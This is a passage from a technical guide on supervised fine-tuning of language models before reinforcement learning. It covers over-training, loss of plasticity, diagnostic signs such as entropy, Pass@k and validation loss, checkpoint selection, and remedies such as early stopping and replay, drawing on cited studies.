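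They found similar limits in smaller models. For Qwen2.5-7B, they ran GRPO from 16 checkpoints. Accuracy under the changed rule rose in all eight runs that started between checkpoints 400 and 1,100, and fell in all three that started earlier and all five that started later. It rose from 14.1% to 19.7% in the run starting at checkpoint 800, but fell from 18.0% to 8.6% in the run starting at checkpoint 1,300. The test had only 234 hands, so individual results are noisy, but the pattern across checkpoints is regular.

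Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the balance between rewarded and unrewarded answers. In the Llama model, recovery worked when the SFT model got roughly 40% to 80% of hands right under the original rule.

This explanation fits the Qwen results less well. The late checkpoints that GRPO harmed had accuracies of 61% to 68%, well inside the supposedly good range, while several that benefited were below 40%. The two latest checkpoints also gained about six points from GRPO under the original rule, so they had not lost their plasticity in general. Improving at the game they had practised seems to have made them worse at the version with different card values.

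The pattern was weaker with ordinary reasoning data. Jin and colleagues also took several SFT checkpoints of their Qwen2.5-3B model and trained each on mathematics with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows their average results on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, safety and truthfulness.

| SFT checkpoint | Before DAPO | After DAPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53.4% | 53.5% | +0.1 |
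| 600 | 50.5% | 52.7% | +2.2 |
| 1,400 | 49.6% | 50.8% | +1.2 |
| 1,800 | 49.1% | 49.2% | 0.0 |
| 2,400 | 48.5% | 46.5% | −2.0 |

Recovery was greatest from checkpoint 600, but the best final score came from checkpoint 200, which had less to recover. No run returned to the 58.2% average of checkpoint 0. Reinforcement learning therefore only partly reversed these losses, and avoiding them would have been better.

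Skipping SFT also had a drawback. After 400 steps of GRPO with no SFT first, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 7.7% to 12.3% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, but its safety score fell from 74.5% to 6.5%.

### An early handoff after a single epoch

Over-training can occur within a single epoch. In *SignalReasoner*, Sun (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B for one epoch on 3,542 worked solutions to graduate-level signal processing problems. Validation loss fell from 1.01 to about 0.68, then rose to 0.71. Reinforcement learning from the final SFT checkpoint gave noticeably worse accuracy than from an intermediate one, so Sun used the intermediate checkpoint for all the main experiments.

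Sun suggests that the final model's answers had become too uniform, but reports neither its entropy nor its accuracy after reinforcement learning. Another possible cause is that over a thousand SFT examples came from problems that also appeared in the reinforcement learning data. The more firmly the model had learned those solutions, the fewer mixed groups those problems would produce.

The benefit of SFT depended on the algorithm. With GRPO, the model reached 34.4% after SFT and 34.5% without it. With GMPO, a variant less sensitive to extreme changes in the probability of single tokens, SFT raised the final score from 34.6% to 39.1%. A checkpoint might therefore be a poor starting point for one algorithm but a reasonable one for another.

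The result agrees with the vulnerability detector, which GRPO improved more after three epochs of SFT than after five. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that stronger SFT checkpoints can perform worse than weaker ones after reinforcement learning, but attributes this to a mismatch between the SFT data and the answers the model later generates. Longer training on mismatched data could also cause over-confidence, so the two explanations may overlap.

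### A model trained to a loss of 0.0004

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They invented biographies and used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B two skills, recalling memorised facts and using new facts from the prompt. They then used GRPO to train the model on questions that needed both. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of an editor's business partner, where the prompt names the editor but the partner appears only in the memorised facts.

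They started GRPO from four SFT checkpoints. The model did poorly when GRPO began after 1,000 steps of SFT, with a training loss of about 0.44. Results improved sharply at 2,000 steps and peaked at about 3,000, where the loss was 0.05. At 4,000 steps the loss was 0.0004, a fifth of that reached by Liu and colleagues' 32-epoch model, but performance after GRPO was no worse than at the peak. A very low training loss is therefore not enough to make a model lose plasticity.

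The most important difference is probably that reinforcement learning gave this model a new task, whereas both stages of the EvoLM experiment trained the model on mathematics problems. This model had practised the two skills thoroughly but solved only about a quarter of the questions that combined them, so it had plenty of both successes and failures.

Another comparison by Cheng and colleagues supports this explanation. GRPO improved accuracy much less when SFT had used the combined questions than when the model had learned only the separate skills. On questions involving relationships that had never appeared in the training questions, GRPO raised accuracy from 26.1% to 33.1% for the model trained on combined questions, and from 22.4% to 50.5% for the model that had learned only the separate skills.

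The 4,000-step model was also less certain than the 32-epoch EvoLM model, with an average entropy of 0.071 against 0.024, though this comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions. Entropy alone can't explain how much GRPO helps. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained on combined questions had almost the same entropy as the 4,000-step model, 0.072, but GRPO improved it far less. The content of SFT seems to matter at least as much as how confident it leaves the model.

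The type of answer may matter too. These questions need a short chain of facts in a fixed style, so a model loses little by always phrasing its facts the same way. A mathematics problem often has several possible approaches, and a model that always tries the same one may never find one that works.

### How far do these results apply to human preferences?

All of these reinforcement learning experiments used rewards that a program could check. Training on human preferences should also require varied answers, because a reward model can only compare the answers it receives. In the earlier France example, people preferred "The capital of France is Paris.", which the moderately trained model gave half the time and the over-trained one only 1.5% of the time. In groups of eight answers, the preferred one would appear at least once 99.6% of the time for the moderately trained model, but only 11%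 of the time for the over-trained one.

Exact ties are less of a concern with a reward model, because it scores answers on a continuous scale. But similar answers tend to get similar scores, and GRPO magnifies small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 0.70 and four score 0.71. Their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. If the 0.01 difference is an error in the reward model, GRPO will train on it as strongly as on a real difference. An over-confident checkpoint may therefore lead to noisy learning with human preferences, whereas with a checkable reward it would have led to no learning.

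*Expand and Prune* (2025) found that the rewards within a group often cluster close to their average, even without exact ties. Answers in the cluster have advantages near zero, so they add little to the update even though they take as much compute to generate as the others.

PPO compares each answer's score with a predicted score rather than with the other scores in the group. If all eight answers score 0.7 and the prediction was 0.5, PPO makes that kind of answer even more likely. Training continues, but it reinforces the habit SFT created and provides no information about alternatives.

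Another option is to reward variety directly. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity score to the accuracy score, so answers in a group can earn different total rewards even when their accuracy scores are equal. In such a group, however, the update favours answers only for being different, whether or not people would prefer them.

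## Signs that supervised fine-tuning has gone too far

The direct test for over-training is to run preference optimisation from several SFT checkpoints and compare the results. Few developers can afford to do this often, so most look for warning signs in the SFT checkpoint instead. Some signs appear in the training log, while others take a few thousand generated answers to measure, but any of them can also change for harmless reasons.

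### Training loss and validation loss

To compare training and validation loss, a developer sets aside a few hundred examples before SFT and computes the loss on their answers at regular intervals during training. If rewordings of one question fall on both sides of the split, the validation loss will partly measure memorisation. The gap between the losses usually widens once the model sees its training examples a second time, so a rise in validation loss is the sign to watch for.

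Validation loss can start rising early. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks for one, two, four or eight epochs. With 8-billion-parameter models, validation loss was always lowest at about two epochs. By eight epochs it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, and it rose even faster in Qwen3-1.7B. Yet a language model that graded the answers rated the eight-epoch models as good as the two-epoch ones or better. Similarly, people preferred InstructGPT's later checkpoints despite their rising validation loss.

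The grades did not reflect some models' loss of ability to follow precise instructions. On IFEval, which tests this ability, the original Qwen3-8B scored about 0.78. After full fine-tuning on customer-support data, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in only about half of the settings, so rising validation loss was not a reliable sign of this damage either. The grades are also a weak independent check because O'Neill and colleagues used the same kind of grading to build their training data.

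Validation loss worked better for comparing learning rates and batch sizes over a single epoch. For a given model, task and method, lower loss correlated with better grades (rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88). This is probably because differences in loss after one epoch mostly reflect how much a model has learned, while later epochs also concentrate its probability on one wording.

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 300 science questions. Between the second and tenth epochs, the model's perplexity on unseen reference solutions rose from 4.5 to 40.5, while its accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%.

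Ruan and colleagues also looked for hidden damage in a model trained on mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was nearly the same after three epochs (75.6%) and ten (76.4%), but the later checkpoint averaged 2.1 points lower on six other tests. It was also more sensitive to harmless changes in the prompt. When the researchers added a friendly opening sentence, its average GSM8K accuracy fell to 72.4%, while the earlier checkpoint's fell only to 74.1%. They recommend choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity is still within a set range.

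### Loss on general text

Validation loss measures performance only on the fine-tuning task. To look for forgetting, a developer can compute the loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text, such as web pages, before SFT and at each checkpoint. This doesn't require generating or grading answers. If the average loss per token rises from 2.5 to 2.6, perplexity rises from 12.2 to 13.5, or about 11%.

The text used to check for forgetting should include some that the original model predicts poorly, because a sample of famous passages could hide damage to rarer knowledge. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been through SFT was fine-tuned again on chemistry, and it forgot least on the examples that its base model had predicted most easily.

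A rise in loss on pretraining-like text doesn't always mean that the model has lost knowledge. After SFT on chat, a model may give ordinary prose less probability simply because it has been trained to predict conversations. Marek and colleagues conclude that forgetting results from drift on the kind of data used in pretraining, which is a good reason to track this loss. But they worked mostly with much smaller models and did not establish how large a rise a user of a 1-billion-parameter model would notice.

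### Scores on unrelated benchmarks

Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but a few common ones can miss large losses. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, far larger than a small model, on legal data. Its scores rose by 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on IFEval, while its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. Their full set of tests also covers answer length and formatting, tool use and whether a model keeps to instructions over several turns. Across seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, they found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting.

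An average over several tests can hide a large loss in one of them. *InstructReplay* (2026) therefore reports both the largest single decline and the average decline over five tests, counting improvements as zero:

$$F = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\max(0,\; G_k^0 - G_k)$$

Here $G_k^0$ is the original model's score on test $k$ and $G_k$ is the fine-tuned model's. Gains don't count towards $F$, so a gain in coding can't cancel a loss in French, but random dips still count as forgetting. Even if no ability has changed, $F$ will average about 0.8 points when the random error in each difference has a standard deviation of 2 points.

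Even the score on a single test can hide losses, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), Qwen2-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 46.2% to 39.7% after fine-tuning, a drop of 6.5 points, but 9.1% of its answers changed from right to wrong. Saving the result for every question makes these changes visible.

On multiple-choice tests, some of the changes are luck. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates the share of questions that would change from right to wrong by chance. With $k$ options and accuracies of $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, it is

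$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

If a small model scores 40% on four-option questions both before and after SFT, guessing alone would change an estimated 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of all answers from right to wrong. This estimate assumes that the two models guess independently, so it is probably too high for two versions of one model. Still, a changed answer does not always mean lost knowledge.

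Some tests are so hard for a small model that its scores can't show forgetting. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the probability a model gives to the correct answer, in bits per byte of text. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the measure rises from 0.26 to 0.66 bits per byte, even if the model's first choice was another word both times. After SFT, this works best with short factual answers, because a model that has learned a new style will give less probability to a long solution written in a different one.

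Forgetting should be measured against the original model. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that comparing each checkpoint with the best score so far exaggerates forgetting, because the best score is partly luck. If a model's true score stays at 40% and each measurement has a random error of about 2 points, the best of ten checkpoints will score about 43% on average, and the last will seem to have lost about 3 points. A developer who wants to compare with the best checkpoint can choose it using half of the sampled answers and measure the decline on the other half.

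### Token entropy

Logging entropy takes little extra compute, since the model already computes its next-token probabilities on the validation answers. Very low entropy is a sign of over-confidence, as in the EvoLM model after 32 epochs of SFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a marked drop in entropy after each epoch of ordinary SFT, so measurements should come from the same point in every epoch.

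Some decline in entropy is normal during SFT. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) confirmed in a large set of tests that SFT narrows the range of a model's answers. A model should also be nearly certain of many tokens, such as the result of a simple sum, and *SED-SFT* (2026) warns that forcing variety on them can lower accuracy. No healthy level of entropy applies to every dataset, so comparisons are meaningful only between checkpoints tested on the same answers.

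The content of the data matters as well as the length of training. In the two series of models compared in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), SFT on reasoning examples from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity, while SFT on broader instruction data removed 38%. On a creative-writing test, the wording of the reasoning model's answers became more varied, from 0.23 to 0.80 on one measure, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Token entropy could miss this kind of narrowing, since a model's wording can vary even when it produces the same story each time.

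### Pass@1 and Pass@k

Repeated sampling tests whether a model still has several ways to reach a right answer. The developer samples $n$ answers to each problem and counts the correct ones, $c$. Averaging the following formula over problems gives an unbiased estimate of Pass@k:

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one correct answer in eight, Pass@4 for that problem is 1 − 35/70, or 50%.

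Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tracked Pass@1, Pass@4 and Pass@32 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B over ten epochs of SFT on mathematics. Pass@1 kept improving, while the other two peaked much earlier. Across 100 solutions per problem, Gemma's later checkpoints gave fewer different answers and used fewer different sequences of arithmetic steps. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more when it started from the checkpoint with the best Pass@4 than when it started from the last one.

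The gap between Pass@1 and Pass@k can shrink even when the model improves on both. If Pass@1 rises from 60% to 80% and Pass@8 from 90% to 92%, the gap falls from 30 points to 12. The warning sign is a fall in Pass@k itself, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause. When Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a broad set of reasoning examples, Pass@k still improved, but more slowly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of Pass@k in published reasoning models, but it tested the effect of reinforcement learning and used at most ten attempts.

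Pass@k is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options has a Pass@8 of 90%.

### Which signs predict the result of reinforcement learning?

Kang and colleagues ran the largest test of these signs. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and compared measurements taken after SFT with results after GRPO. They averaged scores over seven mathematics tests. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after GRPO ($R^2 = 0.43$).

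Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors. In one set of experiments, they took the SFT examples from a single source and varied the number of examples and epochs. They fitted a line on half of the SFT models, used it to predict the final scores of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The table also gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if a measurement puts the models in exactly the right order.

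| Measurement after SFT | Llama3-8B: rank correlation | Llama3-8B: $R^2$ | Mistral-NeMo-12B: rank correlation | Mistral-NeMo-12B: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Validation loss is a poor guide to the quality of an SFT model's answers, but it predicts the results of the next stage well. This is probably because it measures how much probability the model still gives to correct solutions other than the one it is most likely to produce, and GRPO depends on that probability.

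The second set of experiments kept training at one epoch and varied the training examples, for instance by choosing the shortest or the longest. Short examples raised SFT scores quickly, but models trained on them gained less from reinforcement learning. Pass@64 again ranked the models well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for Pass@1. Validation loss was not useful for this comparison because each dataset had its own validation examples, and some were harder to predict than others.

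The predictors are promising, but the evidence for them is limited, even though the study used a million GPU hours. Each comparison in the table used only 16 Llama models or 10 Mistral models, and the $R^2$ values for Mistral varied widely between splits. The statistics exclude the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. Kang and colleagues presented it only as an example because its SFT scores seemed unrelated to its final scores, and several kinds of SFT left it worse after reinforcement learning than no SFT at all. They did not test DPO, so the study doesn't show whether Pass@64 predicts its results.

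Answer length can also help show whether SFT has gone too far when a model is learning to use tools. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, well above the small range, to run code while solving mathematics problems. They describe three stages of SFT. The model first copied the form of tool use, calling the tool often but to little effect, and its answers became long and often hit the length limit. It then learned to use the results. Finally, it began to copy incidental habits of its teacher, such as answer length, and its accuracy levelled off or fell.

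Cheng, Zhang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16, one from each stage. Training collapsed when it started from epoch 1 or epoch 16. The epoch-16 model had higher first-attempt accuracy (Pass@1) than the epoch-8 model, so choosing by Pass@1 would have picked a checkpoint that failed. They recommend choosing by Pass@k and answer length instead.

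The paper attributes the late collapse to overfitting to the teacher. The token probabilities computed by the generation software and the training software differed about five times as much for the epoch-16 model as for the epoch-8 model, and this mismatch makes reinforcement learning unstable. The experiment used only three starting points and one model, so it illustrates the method but is not a strong test of it.

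### KL divergence from the original model

To estimate KL divergence, a developer samples answers from the fine-tuned model and averages the difference between the log-probabilities that it and the original model give them. *TMS* (2026) proves that this limits how much a score can change. For a score between 0 and 1, with $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the fine-tuned one,

$$|\text{change in average score}| \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)}\right]$$

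where the average is over the test prompts $x$. If the divergence is 0.005 on every prompt, the score can change by at most 10 points. But the divergence is for a whole answer. In a 100-token answer, an average of only 0.01 per token adds up to 1, and the limit is then 1.41, which rules out nothing. A very low KL divergence on a set of prompts is therefore reassuring about those prompts, while a high one may be harmless.

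Researchers can measure the divergence on the fine-tuning task without testing old abilities. It predicted forgetting fairly well for Shenfeld and colleagues but less well in *Retaining by Doing*. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on another, though each correlation came from only six measurements.

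KL divergence also rises when SFT works as intended, because teaching a base model to answer questions instead of continuing them changes its output a great deal. It is therefore most useful for choosing between two runs that perform equally well on the same task.

### Copied phrases, repetition and one format for every prompt

Reading a few dozen answers can reveal problems that no average shows, but each symptom needs a comparison before a developer blames long SFT.

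*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) tests for copied text by giving a model the first half of a training example and counting how many short word sequences in its continuation match the real second half. Running the same test on held-out examples provides a baseline, since stock phrases will match there too. Only a higher match rate on the training examples is evidence of memorisation.

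Repetition is a more ambiguous sign. Small models often loop when they always pick the most likely token, with or without SFT, so tests should include the original model, run with the same prompts and sampling settings. Answers that never end can also be a sign of too little training, as in Kopiczko and colleagues' single-epoch models.

When a model answers every prompt in the same format, the problem is easiest to spot on requests unlike its training data, such as a greeting, a request for a poem or a question that needs a one-word answer. In the tool-use project, a 4-billion-parameter model that had SFT on tool-use examples alone kept writing programs when it had no tool, and made up their output. Its accuracy without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its answers reached the length limit.

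### Does choosing a checkpoint beat keeping the last one?

Monitoring is worthwhile only if it leads to a better choice of checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu tested this in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), on 60 finished SFT runs in mathematics with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They used about 300 validation examples to choose a checkpoint from each run, then compared it with the last checkpoint on separate test questions.

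| Rule for choosing | Accuracy compared with the last checkpoint | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 points | −1.37 to −0.09 |
| Highest validation accuracy | +0.01 points | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints' answers | +0.15 points | −0.08 to +0.37 |

Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss gave worse results than keeping the last one. The other two selection rules beat validation loss, but it remained unclear whether they beat the last checkpoint. Twelve new runs on common-sense questions, with 1,024 validation questions, showed the same pattern. When checkpoints were chosen by accuracy, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 improved results by 0.32 points.

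Chang and colleagues also measured how misleading it is to choose a checkpoint and evaluate it on the same questions. The checkpoint with the best accuracy on one half of a test beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

These results are a good reason to distrust small differences between checkpoints. They don't show that the last checkpoint is a safe place to start the next stage, because the study measured only accuracy on the SFT task and didn't test for forgetting or train the models further.

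### A monitoring plan for a 1-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer has 3,600 examples and uses 3,000 for training, 300 for monitoring and 300 for a final comparison. With 30 examples per update, an epoch takes 100 updates. The developer plans four epochs and saves a checkpoint every 50 updates. Before training, the developer takes every measurement on the original model.

| How often | What to log | Test material |
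|---|---|---|
| Every 10 updates | Training loss | The current batch |
| Every 25 updates | Validation loss and token entropy | The 300 monitoring examples |
| Every 25 updates | Loss on general text | About 200,000 tokens, some of them difficult for the original model |
| Every 50 updates | Pass@1, Pass@8 and the share of unfinished answers | 200 of the monitoring prompts, with 16 answers each |
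| Every 100 updates | Unrelated abilities, with the result for each question | About 500 questions, including instruction following, short written answers and any other language the model must keep |
| Every 100 updates | KL divergence, copied text, repetition and format | 100 ordinary prompts and 100 half-finished training examples |

If a task's answers can't be checked, a developer can count the clearly different answers in each group of 16 instead of measuring Pass@k, though no study cited here has tested that count as a predictor.

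No single line of the log is enough for a diagnosis. The thresholds below are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. A developer should adjust them based on how much repeated measurements of the same checkpoint vary.

| Combination of signs | Likely problem | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss rises while training loss falls, but Pass@1, Pass@8 and unrelated scores hold steady | Overfitting, so far mostly to the wording of the examples | Validation loss 10% above its lowest point at two checks in a row |
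| Loss on general text rises and unrelated scores fall, whatever validation loss is doing | Forgetting | General-text loss up by 0.1, and a drop of 5 points on an unrelated test |
| Entropy and Pass@8 fall while Pass@1 holds or rises | Over-confidence | Entropy at half its level after the first epoch, and Pass@8 down by 5 points |
| Many answers don't finish, while Pass@1 and Pass@8 are still rising | Too little SFT | More than 20% of answers unfinished |

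The saved results for each question help separate real losses from noise. If 30 of the 500 answers change from right to wrong and 20 change from wrong to right, the score falls by 2 points. The standard error of that difference is about √50 questions, or 1.4 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. If 60 answers change from right to wrong and 20 change from wrong to right, the score falls by 8 points with a standard error of 1.8, and the developer should take the fall seriously.

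The diagnosis table omits over-training because these measurements can only suggest it. If the signs conflict, the developer can keep two checkpoints, such as the one with the best Pass@8 and the one with the best Pass@1, and run a short version of the next stage from each. For DPO, the runs have to be compared by the quality of their final answers, since the loss starts at the same value from any checkpoint.

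## Preventing the damage during supervised fine-tuning

By the time a training log shows forgetting or over-confidence, some of the damage has already happened. A developer can reduce it beforehand by changing how long SFT runs, which data it uses, how freely the weights can move, or which loss it minimises. These remedies address different problems. Replaying earlier training data helps a model retain old abilities, such as speaking French, while training on varied answers helps to prevent over-confidence but doesn't preserve those abilities.

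### Stopping earlier and lowering the learning rate

Stopping early limits how far the weights move. Verma stops SFT when the loss flattens and token accuracy no longer rises, because by then the model has learned the form of a good answer and reinforcement learning can take over. The rule needs no extra measurements, since both numbers are already in the log. But both come from the SFT data, so they don't show whether the model is losing variety or other abilities.

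Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, recommend stopping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the model's answers are most diverse. They measure diversity with token entropy or self-BLEU, which is lower when a model's answers share less of their wording. In their mathematics experiments, the SFT checkpoint with the best score often wasn't the best starting point for reinforcement learning. The model had drifted too far from the base model even before ordinary overfitting began. The most diverse checkpoints consistently led to better final models.

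This rule works best if diversity rises before it falls. In Aphale and Liu's code model, entropy was highest at the first saved checkpoint, so the rule would have picked that one. A less capable model might not have learned the format by its first checkpoint. Li and colleagues also propose a loss that applies early stopping to single tokens and short stretches of text instead of the whole run, and report that it improves the results further.

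Early stopping is less reliable for preventing forgetting. In the runs by Bethune and colleagues, the loss on pretraining text rose throughout fine-tuning, so small models had already forgotten a good deal by the time validation loss reached its lowest point, when many developers would stop.

Lowering the learning rate is usually a better first step because it affects the whole run, not just the end. Bethune and colleagues used a constant rate of one thirtieth of the peak pretraining rate, or $10^{-5}$ for their 1.27-billion-parameter model. Higher rates moved the model further from its pretrained state, while very low rates might have taken too long to reach the lowest validation loss.

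A lower learning rate requires a longer run, so the fairest way to compare rates is at the same score on the new task rather than after the same number of epochs. Lowering the rate also doesn't work well for some tasks, such as the bar exam questions Joshi and colleagues used.

### More solutions instead of more epochs

If a developer has 3,000 problems with one solution each and plans to train for four epochs, collecting four solutions to each problem and training for one epoch would take the same number of updates. However, it would change which probabilities minimise the loss. The loss would be lowest when the model gives each of four equally common solutions a probability of 0.25, instead of giving a single solution a probability of 1.

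Most research on preparing a model for reinforcement learning has looked at variety among problems. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) instead keeps the problems fixed and varies the solutions, on the grounds that the solutions a model knows determine what it can explore. Writing and checking the extra solutions takes time or computation.

The benefit of varied SFT data may also disappear in the next stage, because GRPO can narrow the wider range of strategies that the data gives the model. *EliteReplay* (2026) tested this on BIRD, a set of questions answered by writing database queries. After SFT on a varied collection of queries, followed by GRPO, the model solved 68.5% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 67.9% for ordinary GRPO. Both models found about three distinct correct strategies. When training kept returning to the varied collection during GRPO, the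 model solved 74.8% and found about nine strategies, though its first-attempt accuracy was lower (52.5% against 56.9%).

With long reasoning examples and a fixed number of updates, Kopiczko and colleagues got better SFT models by repeating a small dataset than by training on more data for fewer epochs. They know of no principled way to choose the dataset's size in advance. A sensible compromise is to repeat the data until the model finishes its answers properly, then add new solutions before adding more epochs.

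### Replay

Replay mixes earlier or general data into fine-tuning. An Amazon team used it on a customer-service model that chose replies from a fixed list. Their paper, *Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues* (Poddar, Szarvas and colleagues, 2022), reports that fine-tuning on a limited set of labelled dialogues made the model steadily worse at general conversation. When they mixed in an equal number of examples from the previous stage, the model improved on both the labelled dialogues and general conversation.

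If a share $p$ of the training data is old, the average loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$$

In the two-weight model, the old task was to output 1 for the input (1, 0) and the new one to output 0 for (1, 1). Training on the new task alone ended at the weights (0, 0) instead of (1, −1), which solves both. With replay, the gradients are

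$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1} = (1-p)(w_1+w_2) + p(w_1-1), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} = (1-p)(w_1+w_2)$$

At (0, 0), the first gradient is now $-p$, so training no longer stops there. It raises $w_1$, which improves performance on the old task but slightly worsens it on the new one, and then lowers $w_2$ to compensate. Both gradients are zero only at (1, −1), however small the share of old data is.

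The share does affect the speed. At a learning rate of 0.1, the later part of training needs this many steps to halve the remaining distance to (1, −1):

| Share of old data | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,390 |
| 10% | 142 |
| 50% | 36 |

With a 1% replay share, training first moves almost to (0, 0) and then recovers slowly. A developer who stopped after 50 steps would conclude that replay had failed. Language models have far more ways to satisfy both tasks, so a small share can work much better for them than it does here.

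#### How much old data to use

Bethune and colleagues ran 1,500 fine-tuning runs with between 0% and 5% pretraining text. Their full formula for the rise in loss on that text is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Replay acts as if the model had $1+Bp$ times as many parameters. For scientific papers, $B$ is 544, so a 1% share has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 6.4 times larger. With 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the formula predicts the following rises in loss:

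| Model | No replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

For the smallest model, mixing in 1% pretraining data prevents about two thirds of the forgetting, although Bethune and colleagues say 1% is enough to prevent it. The constant $E$, about 0.06, remains at any share. They attribute $E$ to a fine-tuning learning rate higher than the one at the end of pretraining, which would undo some of the model's progress even if it trained only on pretraining text.

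Replay helped most when the new domain was unlike the pretraining data. By the same formula, a 1% share of replayed data divides the first term by about 28 for mathematics problems but only by two for Wikipedia.

This protection required little pretraining data. One run with 1% replay used about 600,000 pretraining tokens before reaching its lowest validation loss, though it took more steps to get there. The loss on the new domain hardly changed, and sometimes improved. But too large a share of replay data left too little training on the new task, and repeating a small replay set many times made the model overfit that set as well.

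These runs used ordinary text from each domain, not prompts with example answers, so 1% is a starting point for SFT rather than an established optimum. OpenAI mixed in 10% when preparing InstructGPT for reinforcement learning, and Amazon used half.

Replay can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the best share of general web text mixed in, the models did as well as ordinary fine-tuning would have done with up to 1.87 times as much new data. For code, the figure was only 1.09. They suggest that replay steadies the first few updates and makes the model less likely to overfit a small dataset.

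The gains were smaller with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, where replay improved accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.86%, and accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%. Replay did not help the small models when their pretraining had already included most of the new data. If a share $p$ of the steps goes to replay and the amount of new data stays the same, training takes $1/(1-p)$ times as many steps, so a 10% share adds 11% more steps and a 50% share doubles the number.

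#### What to use without the pretraining data

Most developers of open models don't release their pretraining data, so Kotha and Liang used public substitutes similar to the data from the model's previous training stage. They replayed general instruction data for a chat model and web text for a base model.

The model can also write its own replay data. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with nothing except the marker that begins every text. Although the model had been through chat training, it produced text resembling pretraining data, such as a clinical trial report, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. They used this text as replay data when they taught the model Verilog, the chip-design language, by adding a second term to the loss:

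$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The second term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the replay text. It worked equally well with another developer's public pretraining data.

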